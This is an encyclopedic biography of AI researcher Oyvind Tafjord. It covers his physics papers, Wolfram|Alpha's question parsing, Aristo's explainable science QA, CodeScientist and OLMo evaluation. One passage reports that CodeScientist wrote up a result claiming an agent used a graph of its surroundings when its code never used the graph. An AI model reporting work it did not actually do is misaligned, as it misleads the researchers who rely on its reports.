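# Oyvind Tafjord: career and research at Wolfram|Alpha, the Allen Institute for AI and Google DeepMind

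## Who is Oyvind Tafjord, and what did he do before AI research?

Oyvind Tafjord is a research scientist in artificial intelligence who works on systems that answer questions. He trained as a theoretical physicist and became chief architect of Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to typed questions. He then spent about a decade at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Papers from June and October 2025 list him at Google DeepMind.

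Much of his later work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. At AI2, Tafjord worked with Peter Clark on Aristo, a project to answer school science questions, and later helped evaluate AI2's OLMo language models.

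- 1994: master's degree, Norwegian Institute of Technology
- 1999: doctorate in theoretical physics, Princeton; first paper with a McGill University address
- 2001 at the latest: joins Wolfram Research in Champaign, Illinois
- May 2009: Wolfram|Alpha opens to the public
- 2014: first paper with AI2 colleagues
- 2025 at the latest: joins Google DeepMind

### String theory

The dates of both degrees come from his AI2 staff profile, *Oyvind Tafjord*, which doesn't name a thesis or an adviser. His physics papers, where he spells his first name Øyvind, are about string theory, particularly branes, which are extended objects that can have one or more dimensions. *The Noncommutative Bion Core* (1999), by Constable, Myers and Tafjord, is about what happens where a bundle of one-dimensional branes, called D-strings, meets a three-dimensional brane. Physicists already had a description that starts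 from the three-dimensional brane and treats the strings as a spike sticking out of it, but they expected it to break down at the core of the spike. Constable, Myers and Tafjord started from the strings instead and found that the strings flare out into a funnel, which opens up into the brane. For a bundle of N strings, the two descriptions give formulas for the funnel's radius that differ only by a factor of √(1 − 1/N²), so they agree when N is large. The paper lists McGill, in Montreal, as their permanent address and gives no job titles, but a postdoctoral post would fit the dates.

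Two years later, he and Robert Myers studied a solution of the equations of gravity that contains a naked singularity, a place where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite and no horizon hides it. Such a solution may be unphysical, or the singularity may mark the location of a real object. In *Superstars and Giant Gravitons* (2001), Myers and Tafjord proposed that the object is a collection of "giant gravitons", spherical branes that circle around a curved extra space and swell as their momentum grows. They first used one of the fields in the solution to work out how many spheres of each size there would have to be. If an angle θ measures the size, the density of spheres is N(q/L²) sin 2θ, where q is the charge of the solution, L is the radius of the curved space and N is now the largest momentum that one sphere can carry. They then added up the momentum, using an earlier result that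 a sphere of size θ carries N sin² θ. The sum is N²q/2L², which is exactly the momentum of the singular solution. This is a real cross-check because the count of spheres and the total momentum come from different parts of the solution, although it relies on a formula for single spheres that ignores their own gravity.

The 2001 paper gives Tafjord's address as Wolfram Research, the company behind the technical computing program Mathematica, so he had left academic physics by then. In *Wolfram|Alpha*, a chapter on how the site came about, Cassel (2016) recalls that physicists and mathematicians were well represented on the staff. Many of the site's key developers came out of summer schools devoted to *A New Kind of Science*, a book that the company's founder, Stephen Wolfram, published in 2002, after Tafjord had joined.

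### How Wolfram|Alpha answers a typed question

Stephen Wolfram wanted to make all systematic knowledge computable, so that anyone could type a factual question and have the answer computed. In *The Story of the Making of Wolfram|Alpha*, Wolfram (2010) says he decided to try this around 2004. The site went live on 15 May 2009. It had a single input box, like a search engine, but did not search the web. InfoQ's *Wolfram|Alpha, the Details Behind the Rhombic Hexecontahedron* (2009) lists four main components: a pipeline for curating data, and systems for computing, processing language and presenting the results.

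Wolfram (2019), in *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, gives the example question "What was the gdp of france in 1975?" Wolfram|Alpha first has to parse the question. In the design that the company patented as *Method and system for responding to queries in an imprecise syntax*, a parser splits the input into tokens, groups words into phrases, picks out numbers and checks whether there is enough information to continue. Here "france" is a country, "gdp" is a property of countries, and "1975" is a year.

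Next comes the translation into a formal representation, which in this case is an expression in the Wolfram Language, the programming language that grew out of Mathematica:

`Entity["Country", "France"][Dated["GDP", 1975]]`

The first part identifies the country as France, and the second specifies its GDP and the date. The expression is unambiguous, and a computer can run it as written. For the purposes of the site, Wolfram defines understanding a question as translating it into precise code.

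The system then runs the expression over its own store of data. Wolfram estimated that getting the raw numbers was only about 5% of the work of preparing this data, since staff still had to settle units, definitions and conventions, such as whether −99 in a table means a missing value. MIT Technology Review's *Search Me* (2009) describes a physicist going through US government tables on 150 properties of 7,000 foods a few weeks before the launch to make the abbreviations consistent.

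For the GDP of France, this third step is little more than looking up a number, but other questions need calculation. Gray (2009), in *The Secret behind the Computational Engine in Wolfram|Alpha*, gives the example of the distance to the moon, which changes by as much as a mile a minute and can be more than ten thousand miles off the average in schoolbooks. The site used the moon's orbit to calculate the distance at that moment. Gray counted five million lines of Mathematica code behind the site just before launch, and Wolfram counted more than eight million a year later.

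In the last step, the site presents the results as a report made up of blocks called pods, often with graphs or tables. Heuristics determine which pods appear and in what order. There is no right answer to what a pod should plot or over what range, and Wolfram recalls making hundreds of such decisions a day as the launch approached.

Most of the difficulty is in the translation, because people type queries that can mean several things. The patent's example is the one-word query "Manhattan". The program looks the word up in a database of entities and finds a city in New York, smaller ones in Illinois and Kansas, an island, a bridge, a periodical and a film. It can rank the cities by an attribute such as population, and all the readings by information about the user, such as location, and by a "fame index", which might come from the number of links to an encyclopedia entry. A formula combines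 the rankings, and the program uses the top reading. The results page then shows this assumption and links to the other readings, so the user can correct a wrong guess with one click.

Dates sometimes need no ranking, since the month must come first in 11/13/08. Formulas are harder to interpret. If someone types "mortgage" and "2000", the number could be a monthly payment, a loan or a year. If the interest rate is missing, the program can fill in a default from its database. It then sends the chosen interpretation to a set of modules that the patent calls scanners, which do things like draw plots, find roots and evaluate integrals. The scanners pass results to each other until none produces anything new.

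Earlier attempts at computer understanding of language had disappointed, and Wolfram gives much of the credit for this one's success to its store of data. A system with facts about apples as fruit and about Apple as a company can tell that "apple vitamin C" is about the first and "apple net income" about the second. The patent, by contrast, presents the ranking as a method that doesn't need an elaborate body of world knowledge. The two accounts can be reconciled because the inventors wanted to avoid a huge hand-made map of how concepts relate to each other, while plain attributes like population were already in the database for other reasons.

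Cassel calls the first stage "effectively a compiler for a very ambiguous programming language". A compiler turns code into machine instructions. Staff tuned the scores for competing readings by hand. "Bra size chart" could ask for the population of the Italian city of Bra over time, so the rules allow that reading but score the garment higher. Wolfram writes that the first choice is correct the vast majority of the time, but he gives no figure. The team preferred to give no answer rather than a wrong one, and every day staff went through the inputs the site had failed to interpret.

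This approach was unfashionable at the time. Cassel contrasts it with Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by searching through text and using statistics to choose among candidate answers. The language models that Tafjord later studied at AI2 take the statistical approach much further than Watson did.

### What the chief architect did

AI2 describes Tafjord's role as "integral" and says it ranged from parsing algorithms and knowledge representation to the architecture of the whole system. In the French example, these correspond to splitting up the question, the form of the resulting expression, and how all the parts fit together. Although this description comes from his next employer, other records support much of it. In *The Technology behind Wolfram|Alpha*, Tafjord (2009) presented the system to Mathematica users at their conference in Champaign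 in the year of the launch, as a member of the company's research and development department.

The patents are more specific. Patent Leaderboard's *Oyvind Tafjord* lists four, all with Stephen Wolfram as co-inventor:

| Patent | Granted |
|---|---|
| Entity pages (also with Christopher Williamson) | July 2013 |
| Method and system for responding to queries in an imprecise syntax | July 2014 |
| Assumption mechanism for queries | December 2015 |
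| Method and system for providing answers to queries | September 2018 |

The second of these is the source of the Manhattan example, and it goes back to a provisional application that the company filed on 15 May 2009, the day the site went live. So Tafjord helped invent the method for guessing what a user meant and showing that guess. Cassel's description of the site matches the patent on the main points, since the site scores possible readings, shows one of them and lets the user switch to the others. The running site may still have differed from the patent in some details.

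The last patent applies the same idea to speech. By 2013 phone assistants were passing questions on to Wolfram|Alpha and reading the answers aloud, and a spoken answer can't include a row of links. In *Method and system for providing answers to queries* (Wolfram and Tafjord, 2018), the server sends the answer along with separate data about how it interpreted the question. The phone can use this data to build a full sentence. Asked for the population of Manhattan, it could name Manhattan, New York, in its reply, and a listener who meant the one in Kansas would notice the mistake. The patent's main claim requires that this extra information be absent from the original question. Merely repeating the user's words would not reveal a misreading.

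Tafjord had the title of chief architect, but Wolfram recalls a couple of hundred people working on the project before its launch, with outside experts advising on each field. Wolfram also says that he personally devised many of the rules for the pods. The patents link Tafjord most strongly to interpreting questions and returning answers, and give much less evidence of his part in the data or the tens of thousands of algorithms.

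### The move to AI2

The date Tafjord joined AI2 is not public, but the gap between the records of his work at Wolfram and at AI2 is small. The provisional application for his last Wolfram patent dates from October 2013. On 13 December 2014, a Montreal workshop on the automated construction of knowledge bases included a paper by Peter Clark, Tafjord and five others (AKBC, 2014). Oren Etzioni, AI2's chief executive, gave a talk there the same day called "The View from AI2". Slides with that title list Tafjord among the research scientists, with Clark as leader and "Princeton" next to Tafjord's name (Etzioni, *The View from AI2*). In *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past*, Markoff (2014) counted 30 researchers at AI2 that same week and expected 50 soon, so Tafjord was one of its early researchers. A shorter profile from AI2 gives his title as Senior Research Scientist and Engineer.

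The 2014 paper, which won a best paper award, starts from knowledge that can't be stored in a table the way countries' GDPs can, such as "Metal objects can conduct electricity." At Wolfram|Alpha, experts had prepared each field by hand, but Clark, Tafjord and their colleagues wanted a program to collect statements like this from textbooks and use them to answer questions.

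## What did he work on in the Aristo project with Peter Clark?

The 2014 paper was an early product of Aristo, the school science project that AI2 launched that year. Aristo came from Paul Allen's dream of a "Digital Aristotle", an easy-to-use program that would hold a vast store of knowledge.

Clark, Etzioni and colleagues argued in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that school exams are easy to mark and easy for outsiders to understand. Examiners also write them without any AI system in mind, so anyone can compare a program's score with a student's. The questions seem to need more than looking things up. One for eighth graders asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. To work out that they move faster, a student has to combine a fact about science (particles move faster at higher temperatures) with common sense (melting something means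 heating it). The first version of Aristo scored well below 50% even on multiple-choice questions for fourth graders, where guessing gets about 25%.

### From search engines to language models

Tafjord wrote a 2016 paper with Clark and five others called *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. At the time, Aristo used several programs, called solvers, that each tried to answer the question independently, and then combined their results.

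The retrieval solver was built around a search engine. It joined the question to each possible answer, searched a large collection of web text and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. This works for "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", because plenty of pages mention that barometers measure air pressure. A statistical solver measured how strongly the words of the question go with the words of each answer, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

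PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the phrases x and y within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what this would be if the two phrases were unrelated. The solver averaged the score over all pairs of phrases and chose the answer with the highest average. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a question that both methods fail on: which property of a mineral can you determine just by looking at it? The answer is luster, but the web text contained no sentence saying this, and "mineral" turns up unusually often near the wrong answer "hardness". The inference part of Aristo was meant for harder questions, and reasoned with facts and rules that programs had extracted from text. In 2016, the best AI system got only 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam.

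By 2019 Aristo had eight solvers, six of which used retrieval, statistics or reasoning. One of these six grew out of Tafjord's work on how an increase or decrease in one thing affects another. He was first author of two sets of questions on this, QuaRel and QuaRTz. The solver drew on 50,000 statements such as "A sunscreen with a higher SPF protects the skin longer."

The other two solvers accounted for most of the improvement. They used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which other groups had already trained on large amounts of text. The Aristo team trained them further, first on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions. For each option, Aristo retrieved relevant sentences and gave them to the model with the question and the option. The model scored each option, and Aristo chose the one with the highest score.

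With these additions, Aristo got 91.6% on the eighth-grade New York Regents science exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade one. The eighth-grade test set had 119 questions, so Aristo missed about ten. To check that it hadn't tuned the system to its own data, the team also ran Aristo on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which weren't in its data sets. Aristo averaged 93.3% on those.

These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the questions on the eighth-grade exam and about 40% of those on the twelfth-grade exam.

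Clark and colleagues also tested what Aristo could do without any special training. It scored 94% on questions involving "not", but only 6% on simple counting questions, which is worse than guessing, because it kept choosing "three". When asked how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, it chose 365 days over 30 days, even though it had retrieved several sentences giving the answer as 27.3 days. These results support an earlier warning by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that exams for people don't test what people find easy, such as counting.

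In 2018 the team released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a benchmark of 7,787 exam questions. Its Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both a retrieval solver and a word-association solver got wrong. None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried at the time did significantly better than guessing on this set.

Models have since surpassed all of these scores. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls ARC "effectively saturated", with many models doing better than people even on the Challenge Set. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B gets 88% on it after some extra training. Scores have also risen on much harder tests. On GPQA, a set of science questions by PhD-level experts, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to *FrontierScience* (2026), which introduces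 harder questions.

### From right answers to explained answers

The language models raised Aristo's scores but made its answers harder to understand. The team could see which sentences Aristo had retrieved, but not how the models used them. In much of his work with Clark from 2020 on, Tafjord tried to get a system to show why its answer follows from the information it has.

They began with tiny artificial worlds, where it is clear what follows from what. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave a language model facts and rules in plain English, such as "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and asked whether Bob is green. The model was right 99% of the time. A model trained on chains of at most three steps still scored 97.6% on questions that needed five. The paper leaves open whether this counts as "reasoning".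 The model answered only true or false.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added proofs. An earlier system, PRover, also produced proofs, but the steps in them were not guaranteed to match its model's own answers. ProofWriter can draw one conclusion from one rule, add it to the list of facts and repeat, so the finished proof records the steps it took. It got 96.2% of the proofs exactly right, compared with 87.1% for PRover.

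In both papers, the researchers supplied all the facts. A science question doesn't include the facts needed to answer it, so a system that explains its answer has to get them from somewhere else.

### How Entailer builds a chain of reasoning

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) designed *Entailer*, which gets its facts from a language model, to give answers that follow from the model's own beliefs. They count a statement as a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. They call a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if the model affirms every step. A truthful chain in this sense can still be false, since the model may affirm false statements.

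A chain consists of entailments, in which one statement follows from others. An entailment is valid if a person would typically draw the conclusion, which is a looser standard than in formal logic.

Entailer uses one language model for three tasks. The model can propose premises that might entail a given statement, score from 0 to 1 whether a statement is true, and score whether a conclusion follows from some premises, regardless of whether those premises are true.

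One question in the paper is whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. Entailer turns each option into a statement, such as "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle", and then tries to prove each one.

For the belt buckle, the model generates two premises: "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" and "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals." In the most thorough setting, it generates six such sets of premises. Entailer then has the model score each premise and the inference, and discards any set with a score below 0.5. This check is essential because the model will generate premises for any claim, even a false one. An early version produced the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The researchers had crowdworkers label thousands of bad arguments like this one, and used the labels to train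 the model to reject them.

The score of a proof is the product of the scores of its premises and the score of the inference:

proof score = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(inference)

Entailer keeps the proposal with the highest score and then tries to prove each premise in the same way. Here it supports "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" with "Metal is sometimes magnetic" and "A belt buckle is made of metal." It keeps this extra step only if the proof gives the premise a higher score than the model gives it when asked directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the premise 0.60 when asked directly, but gives 0.95 to each of the two supporting statements and to the inference. The proof then scores 0.95³, or about 0.86, which replaces the 0.60. If the other premise scores 0.98 and the main inference 0.97, the belt buckle scores about 0.82. Entailer does the same for the table,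 the cup and the plate, and chooses the option with the best proof.

This works best when the model has low confidence in a conclusion but high confidence in the reasons for it. For example, the model had low confidence about whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high confidence that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct. This approach helps less with plain facts, such as Jupiter being the largest planet.

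The researchers tested Entailer on two sets of questions, OpenBookQA (OBQA) and QuaRTz, without training it on either. With explanations, it got 75.2% on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz. The same model got 75.2% and 74.1% when asked about each option directly, so the explanations left accuracy about the same. Generating them took about six minutes per question for chains of up to three steps.

Tafjord and colleagues tested whether the chains make sense to people by asking six annotators from AI2 to compare 100 pairs of explanations. Each pair had a one-step proof from Entailer and a free-text explanation from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system by Tafjord and Clark. The order was random, and the annotators didn't know that two systems were involved. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred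 Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

This is good evidence that the proofs are clearer than Macaw's explanations. But the annotators were colleagues of the researchers, and they only saw explanations of correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether a proof helps people notice a wrong answer. The paper's list of failures suggests that noticing one could be hard. In one failure, Entailer concludes that plants in a desert grow closer together, because deserts have little water and plants crowd together to conserve it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reader has to know that the second premise is false to notice the error.

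### Repairing contradictory beliefs

Entailer relies on the model's beliefs being mostly consistent, but they often aren't. One model answered that oxygen is colorless and then, when asked what color it is, answered that it is blue. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, had already tried to address this by storing a model's answers in a memory and checking them for conflicts. Their model answered yes both when asked whether a pine is a plant and when asked whether it is a vertebrate. A program called a constraint solver then looks for the smallest change that removes the conflict, where changing an answer counts as larger if the model was more confident in it. Rejecting "plant" would conflict with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejects "vertebrate".

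The solver and a second mechanism, which gives the model relevant earlier answers, together raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 69% to 87%. The solver could also introduce errors, and once changed a correct answer to "a rat is a cat" because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats. The method depended on more than 2,000 constraints the researchers had gathered by hand.

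*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which gets its constraints from the model instead. It uses Entailer's model to build a network of statements and inferences around each question, with more than 350 statements on average. In one example, the model denied that heating ice will leave a puddle, although it affirmed that heating ice makes it melt and that melting leaves a puddle. The solver correctly changed the first answer.

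The researchers define consistency as how often the system affirms the conclusion of a rule when it affirms the premises. REFLEX raised it by 8 to 11 percentage points, for example from 87.0% to 96.1% on one set of questions. An increase is expected because the solver is designed to remove such conflicts. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 79.4% to 79.9% on the same questions and falling slightly on another set. I think the results differ from BeliefBank's because hand-checked constraints bring in outside knowledge, while REFLEX can only weigh the model's beliefs against each other.

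### Did the chain cause the answer?

The main objection to this line of work is that a model can affirm a premise without having used it to reach its answer. If a language model answers "yes" to "Is a belt buckle made of metal?", this doesn't show that the fact played any part in its choice of the belt buckle.

The researchers can reply that in Entailer the chain does determine the answer, because the system always picks the option with the best proof. If the model's score for a premise changed enough, the answer would change too. They also tried a version that used either the proof or the model's direct answer, whichever had the higher confidence. On 16.8% of the OBQA questions, that version chose an option other than the one with the best proof, and Tafjord and colleagues accept that its proofs are not always faithful.

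This is a good reply about the system as a whole, but not about the language model inside it. The proof doesn't explain why the model proposed those premises or gave one of them a score of 0.95. Kassner and colleagues explicitly describe REFLEX's explanations as faithful to the overall system, and make no claims about the language model's internal reasoning. The proof may still be enough for a user who wants to find and correct a false premise.

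### CodeScientist and later work

Tafjord kept working with Clark, and their interest moved from systems that answer science questions to systems that do research. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built CodeScientist, a system that comes up with ideas for experiments, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. They gave it 57 papers about AI agents and virtual environments, and examples of working code. A language model combined these into about 2,000 ideas. An expert chose 50 and added brief comments, and the system tried each one five times, at an average cost of about $4 per run.

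The system flagged 19 results as possible discoveries. Three outside researchers read the system's papers, and a majority of them judged 13 of the results at least minimally sound and new. One of the system's developers then examined the code and reran the experiments with more data, which eliminated 7 of those. The remaining 6 are modest. One is that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a virtual environment is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

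Here too, the rejected results show why reading the explanation isn't enough. In one, the system reported that an agent did better when it built and checked a graph of its surroundings. The agent did build the graph, but the code never used it and chose actions at random. Jansen and colleagues found such errors hard to spot because the code did contain most of what the paper described.

CodeScientist came out in March 2025 and gives AI2 as Tafjord's affiliation. By then he had been publishing on OLMo for more than a year, so the two lines of work overlapped. Many of his co-authors had also been with him for a long time:

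- Ashish Sabharwal worked on the 2014 paper, the 2016 version of Aristo, ARC and REFLEX.
- Kyle Richardson worked on the 2019 version of Aristo, the "soft reasoners" paper and REFLEX.
- Bhavana Dalvi Mishra worked on ProofWriter, Entailer and CodeScientist.
- Peter Jansen, the first author of CodeScientist, had helped create EntailmentBank, the collection of worked explanations on which Entailer was trained.
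- Yuling Gu worked with Tafjord and Clark on Digital Socrates, a model that criticizes other models' explanations, and with Tafjord on OLMES, a standard for evaluating language models.

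## What did he contribute to the OLMo open language models?

Tafjord contributed mainly to OLMo's evaluation, which means measuring how well the models answer questions and predict text. OLMo (Open Language Model) is a family of language models that AI2 trains from scratch and publishes with their data and code. The first OLMo paper has 43 authors.

### What AI2 released in February 2024

Most open models before OLMo came only with their weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run the model, and some code for running it. Anyone can use or modify an open-weights model like this, but outsiders can't see which texts it learned from. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, describe a release that also included:

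- the training data, a collection called Dolma with about 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, scientific papers, books, Reddit and Wikipedia
- the code for preparing the data and for training and evaluating the models
- the training logs, and more than 500 snapshots per model, one for every 1,000 steps of training

OLMo was released in four versions with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 1 billion. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The code and weights had a permissive licence that allows commercial use, and Dolma had a separate licence from AI2. According to the newsletter Interconnects, people were still debating whether such a release counts as "open source".

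Because the order of the training data is also public, a researcher can work out which texts the model saw between two snapshots and compare its behavior before and after. The earlier Pythia models, also released with their data and snapshots, allowed the same kind of study but were weaker. On eight benchmarks, the 7B OLMo averaged 69.3%, compared with 63.0% for a Pythia model of about the same size and 70.5% for Meta's Llama 2, for which only the weights were public.

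*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation, which has 7B, 13B and 32B versions. On a harder set of ten benchmarks, the new 7B model averages 62.9, up from 38.3 for the original. The 32B version averages 73.3, close to the 74.9 of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weights model.

### What the contribution statements say

Tafjord is the sixth author on the first OLMo paper. Its contribution statement lists him only under "evaluation suite and tooling", with his surname misspelled as "Tajford", alongside ten others including Dirk Groeneveld, Jesse Dodge and Yuling Gu. The statement doesn't credit him with training the models, building Dolma or turning OLMo into a chat assistant, although he is one of many co-authors on the Dolma paper.

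The team evaluated the models on benchmarks every 1,000 training steps and used the results to choose the architecture, training settings and data mix.

His part in OLMo 2 is harder to establish because that paper has no category for evaluation. It lists him among 18 people who developed the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and among 13 who developed the versions that follow instructions. It describes both jobs as "including training and data curation". The only people on both lists are Tafjord and Gu, who are also listed first on the paper for OLMES, the standard that the team used to evaluate the base models. The most likely explanation is that they evaluated both kinds of model. But the OLMo 2 paper gives only people's main roles, and he may also have worked on training or data.

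### Why one model can have several scores

Researchers often compare a new model with scores that other groups have published. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, showed how misleading this can be. They collected published scores on the Challenge Set of ARC, the science benchmark from the Aristo project, and compared them with their own:

| Who ran the test | How the model answers | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
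|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | Full answer texts | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Meta | Letters | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Letters | 67.3% | 79.3% |

Someone reading the leaderboard would conclude that the two models are about equally good, while Meta's figures put them 11 points apart.

One of the easier ARC questions asks what Earth's core is mainly made of: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the letter format, the prompt lists all four options with the letters A to D, and the model has to pick B. The cloze format leaves out the list. The evaluator puts each answer after the question in turn and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

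The cloze format is useful for weak models, which may have learned the relevant facts but not how lettered options work. The eight weakest of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested scored little better than chance on the Challenge Set with letters, but scored higher with cloze. For strong models, cloze gives scores that are too low. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on the Challenge Set with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Cloze also doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", which makes no sense without the list.

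Cloze scores also depend on how the evaluator corrects for length. A long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one simply because it has more words to predict. If q is the question and a is an answer, three common ways to score the answer are:

- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- per character: ln P(a | q) / (number of characters in a)
- relative to the answer's usual probability: ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

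Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right answer, "iron", a probability of 0.20 and "magma" 0.15. Without the correction, the model gets the question right. Counting the space before each word, "iron" has five characters and "magma" six, so their scores per character are −0.322 and −0.316. "Magma" now scores higher, and the model gets the question wrong. The correction hurts here because the right answer is the shortest, but it usually helps. On the easier ARC questions, it gave the best results for 13 of the 15 models.

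The last formula is a form of the pointwise mutual information that one of Aristo's solvers used. It helps when the right answer has unusual wording. A model rarely produces "whirlpool bath" when "bathtub" would also fit, so the formula measures how much the question raises the probability of each phrase.

The prompt normally includes a few other questions with their answers, to show the model what to do. The choice of these examples can affect the model's answer too. If four of the five examples have the answer A, a model may lean towards A even when the correct answer, iron, is B. Examples that a program picks at random can also contain mistakes.

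### What OLMES prescribes

OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and settles each of these choices in advance:

- It gives the exact wording of the prompt for every benchmark.
- It supplies five examples per benchmark, which the researchers chose by hand so that the answers are balanced.
- It sets the length correction for cloze: per character for five benchmarks, relative to the usual probability for three, and none for the other two.
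- It requires both formats and reports the higher score.

Gu and colleagues tested how much the remaining details matter by changing the punctuation and some of the wording in the prompt, replacing three of the five examples, or doing both. Across five models and three benchmarks, no score changed by more than 2.8 points, which is small compared with the effect of the format.

Reporting the higher score means the test format can change between versions of a model if the newer one has learned to use letters. The first 7B OLMo scores 46.4% on the Challenge Set using cloze, and its April 2024 successor scores 66.9% using letters. Some of this gain may come from learning the format rather than more science. Gu and colleagues accept the switch because they consider letters the more realistic test for any model that can handle them.

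The standard they published covers only multiple-choice questions and is meant for base models. The OLMo 2 team used a larger suite under the same name, with tasks where the model has to write out an answer. They also set some benchmarks aside and didn't look at their results while developing the models, which guards against gradually tuning a model to the tests the team keeps checking.

### Using small models to predict large ones

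A team can't afford to train a large model on every dataset it is considering, so it trains small ones and extrapolates. Tafjord is a co-author of two papers about how to do this. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a series of small models of increasing size, the "ladder", to predict how a larger one will do on a benchmark. The prediction has two steps, because accuracy can stay near chance for a long time and then jump, while a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls more smoothly. In a simplified version, the formulas are:

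L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

C is the computation used in training, L is the loss and Acc is the accuracy. The first curve falls towards a floor, E, and the second is S-shaped. Researchers fit the other constants to the small models' results, then use the large model's C to calculate its expected accuracy. The original method treats model size and the amount of data separately instead of combining them in C.

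In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small models identify the better of two datasets, because even a prediction close to the true score can lead to the wrong choice when the datasets are nearly equal in quality. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. The work took about 820,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model on the ten OLMES benchmarks.

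Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training one of these models takes roughly 2% of the computation needed for a 1B model, by the paper's formula. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods based on curves like the ones above, but none led to better decisions for the same amount of computation. This is surprising because ranking the small models can't predict when one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. The curves often cross, but real crossings are hard to distinguish from random variation between runs.

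The choice of metric for the small models also matters. On two programming benchmarks, small models get almost everything wrong, so their accuracy is little help in comparing datasets. When the team instead used the probability the models gave to the correct answer, the team picked the better dataset about 80% of the time. This didn't work for two math benchmarks.

The largest models in this study have only 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the 80% figure would hold at 7 billion or 32 billion. All the models were also trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and other ratios might give different results.

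### Should developers release this much?

Groeneveld and colleagues argue that researchers need full access to language models to study their biases and risks. The OLMo team removed training documents that overlapped with Paloma, a benchmark of text from 585 domains that Tafjord also worked on, so they knew the model wasn't being tested on passages it had seen in training. Outsiders can't check this for a model whose data is secret. Walsh and colleagues cite studies in which other groups used fully open models to examine memorization and how models acquire concepts.

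The most serious objection to releasing a model's weights is that people can misuse the model and the developer can't take the weights back. The first OLMo paper contains some evidence for this concern. On prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, the base model produced toxic text 81.4% of the time. Further training reduced this to 1.7%, but AI2 also released the base model, so anyone can download it.

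Groeneveld and colleagues explain their choice of licence by saying they consider the risk of misuse relatively low, because OLMo is mainly a tool for scientists. They add that a stricter licence wouldn't remove the risk, since comparable models were already available on permissive terms. They also say their models had not been adapted as chatbots, but this was soon out of date, as AI2 lists an instruction-following version among its releases.

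The point about comparable models is convincing for the first OLMo, which was no better than Llama 2. It would not justify releasing a model more capable than any already available, and each developer could use it to excuse the next release. The misuse risk also comes mostly from the weights, and Meta had released Llama 2's weights too. OLMo mainly added the data and the snapshots, which help researchers most.

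### OLMo in 2026 and his collaborators

Work on OLMo's software has continued. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (November 2026) describes using the project's training library for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network for each token. Tafjord was at Google DeepMind by June 2025, so he probably had little part in the models AI2 has trained since then.

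Hannaneh Hajishirzi led the first OLMo project with Noah Smith and co-wrote the OLMES and model ladder papers. Groeneveld, the first author of the original OLMo paper, worked on its data, training and evaluation, and later on the model ladder and DataDecide. Dodge co-wrote the original OLMo, OLMES, model ladder and DataDecide papers, and helped assess the risks of the first release. Akshita Bhagia, who led the model ladder paper, and Ian Magnusson, who led the DataDecide paper, had been in the original evaluation group with Tafjord.

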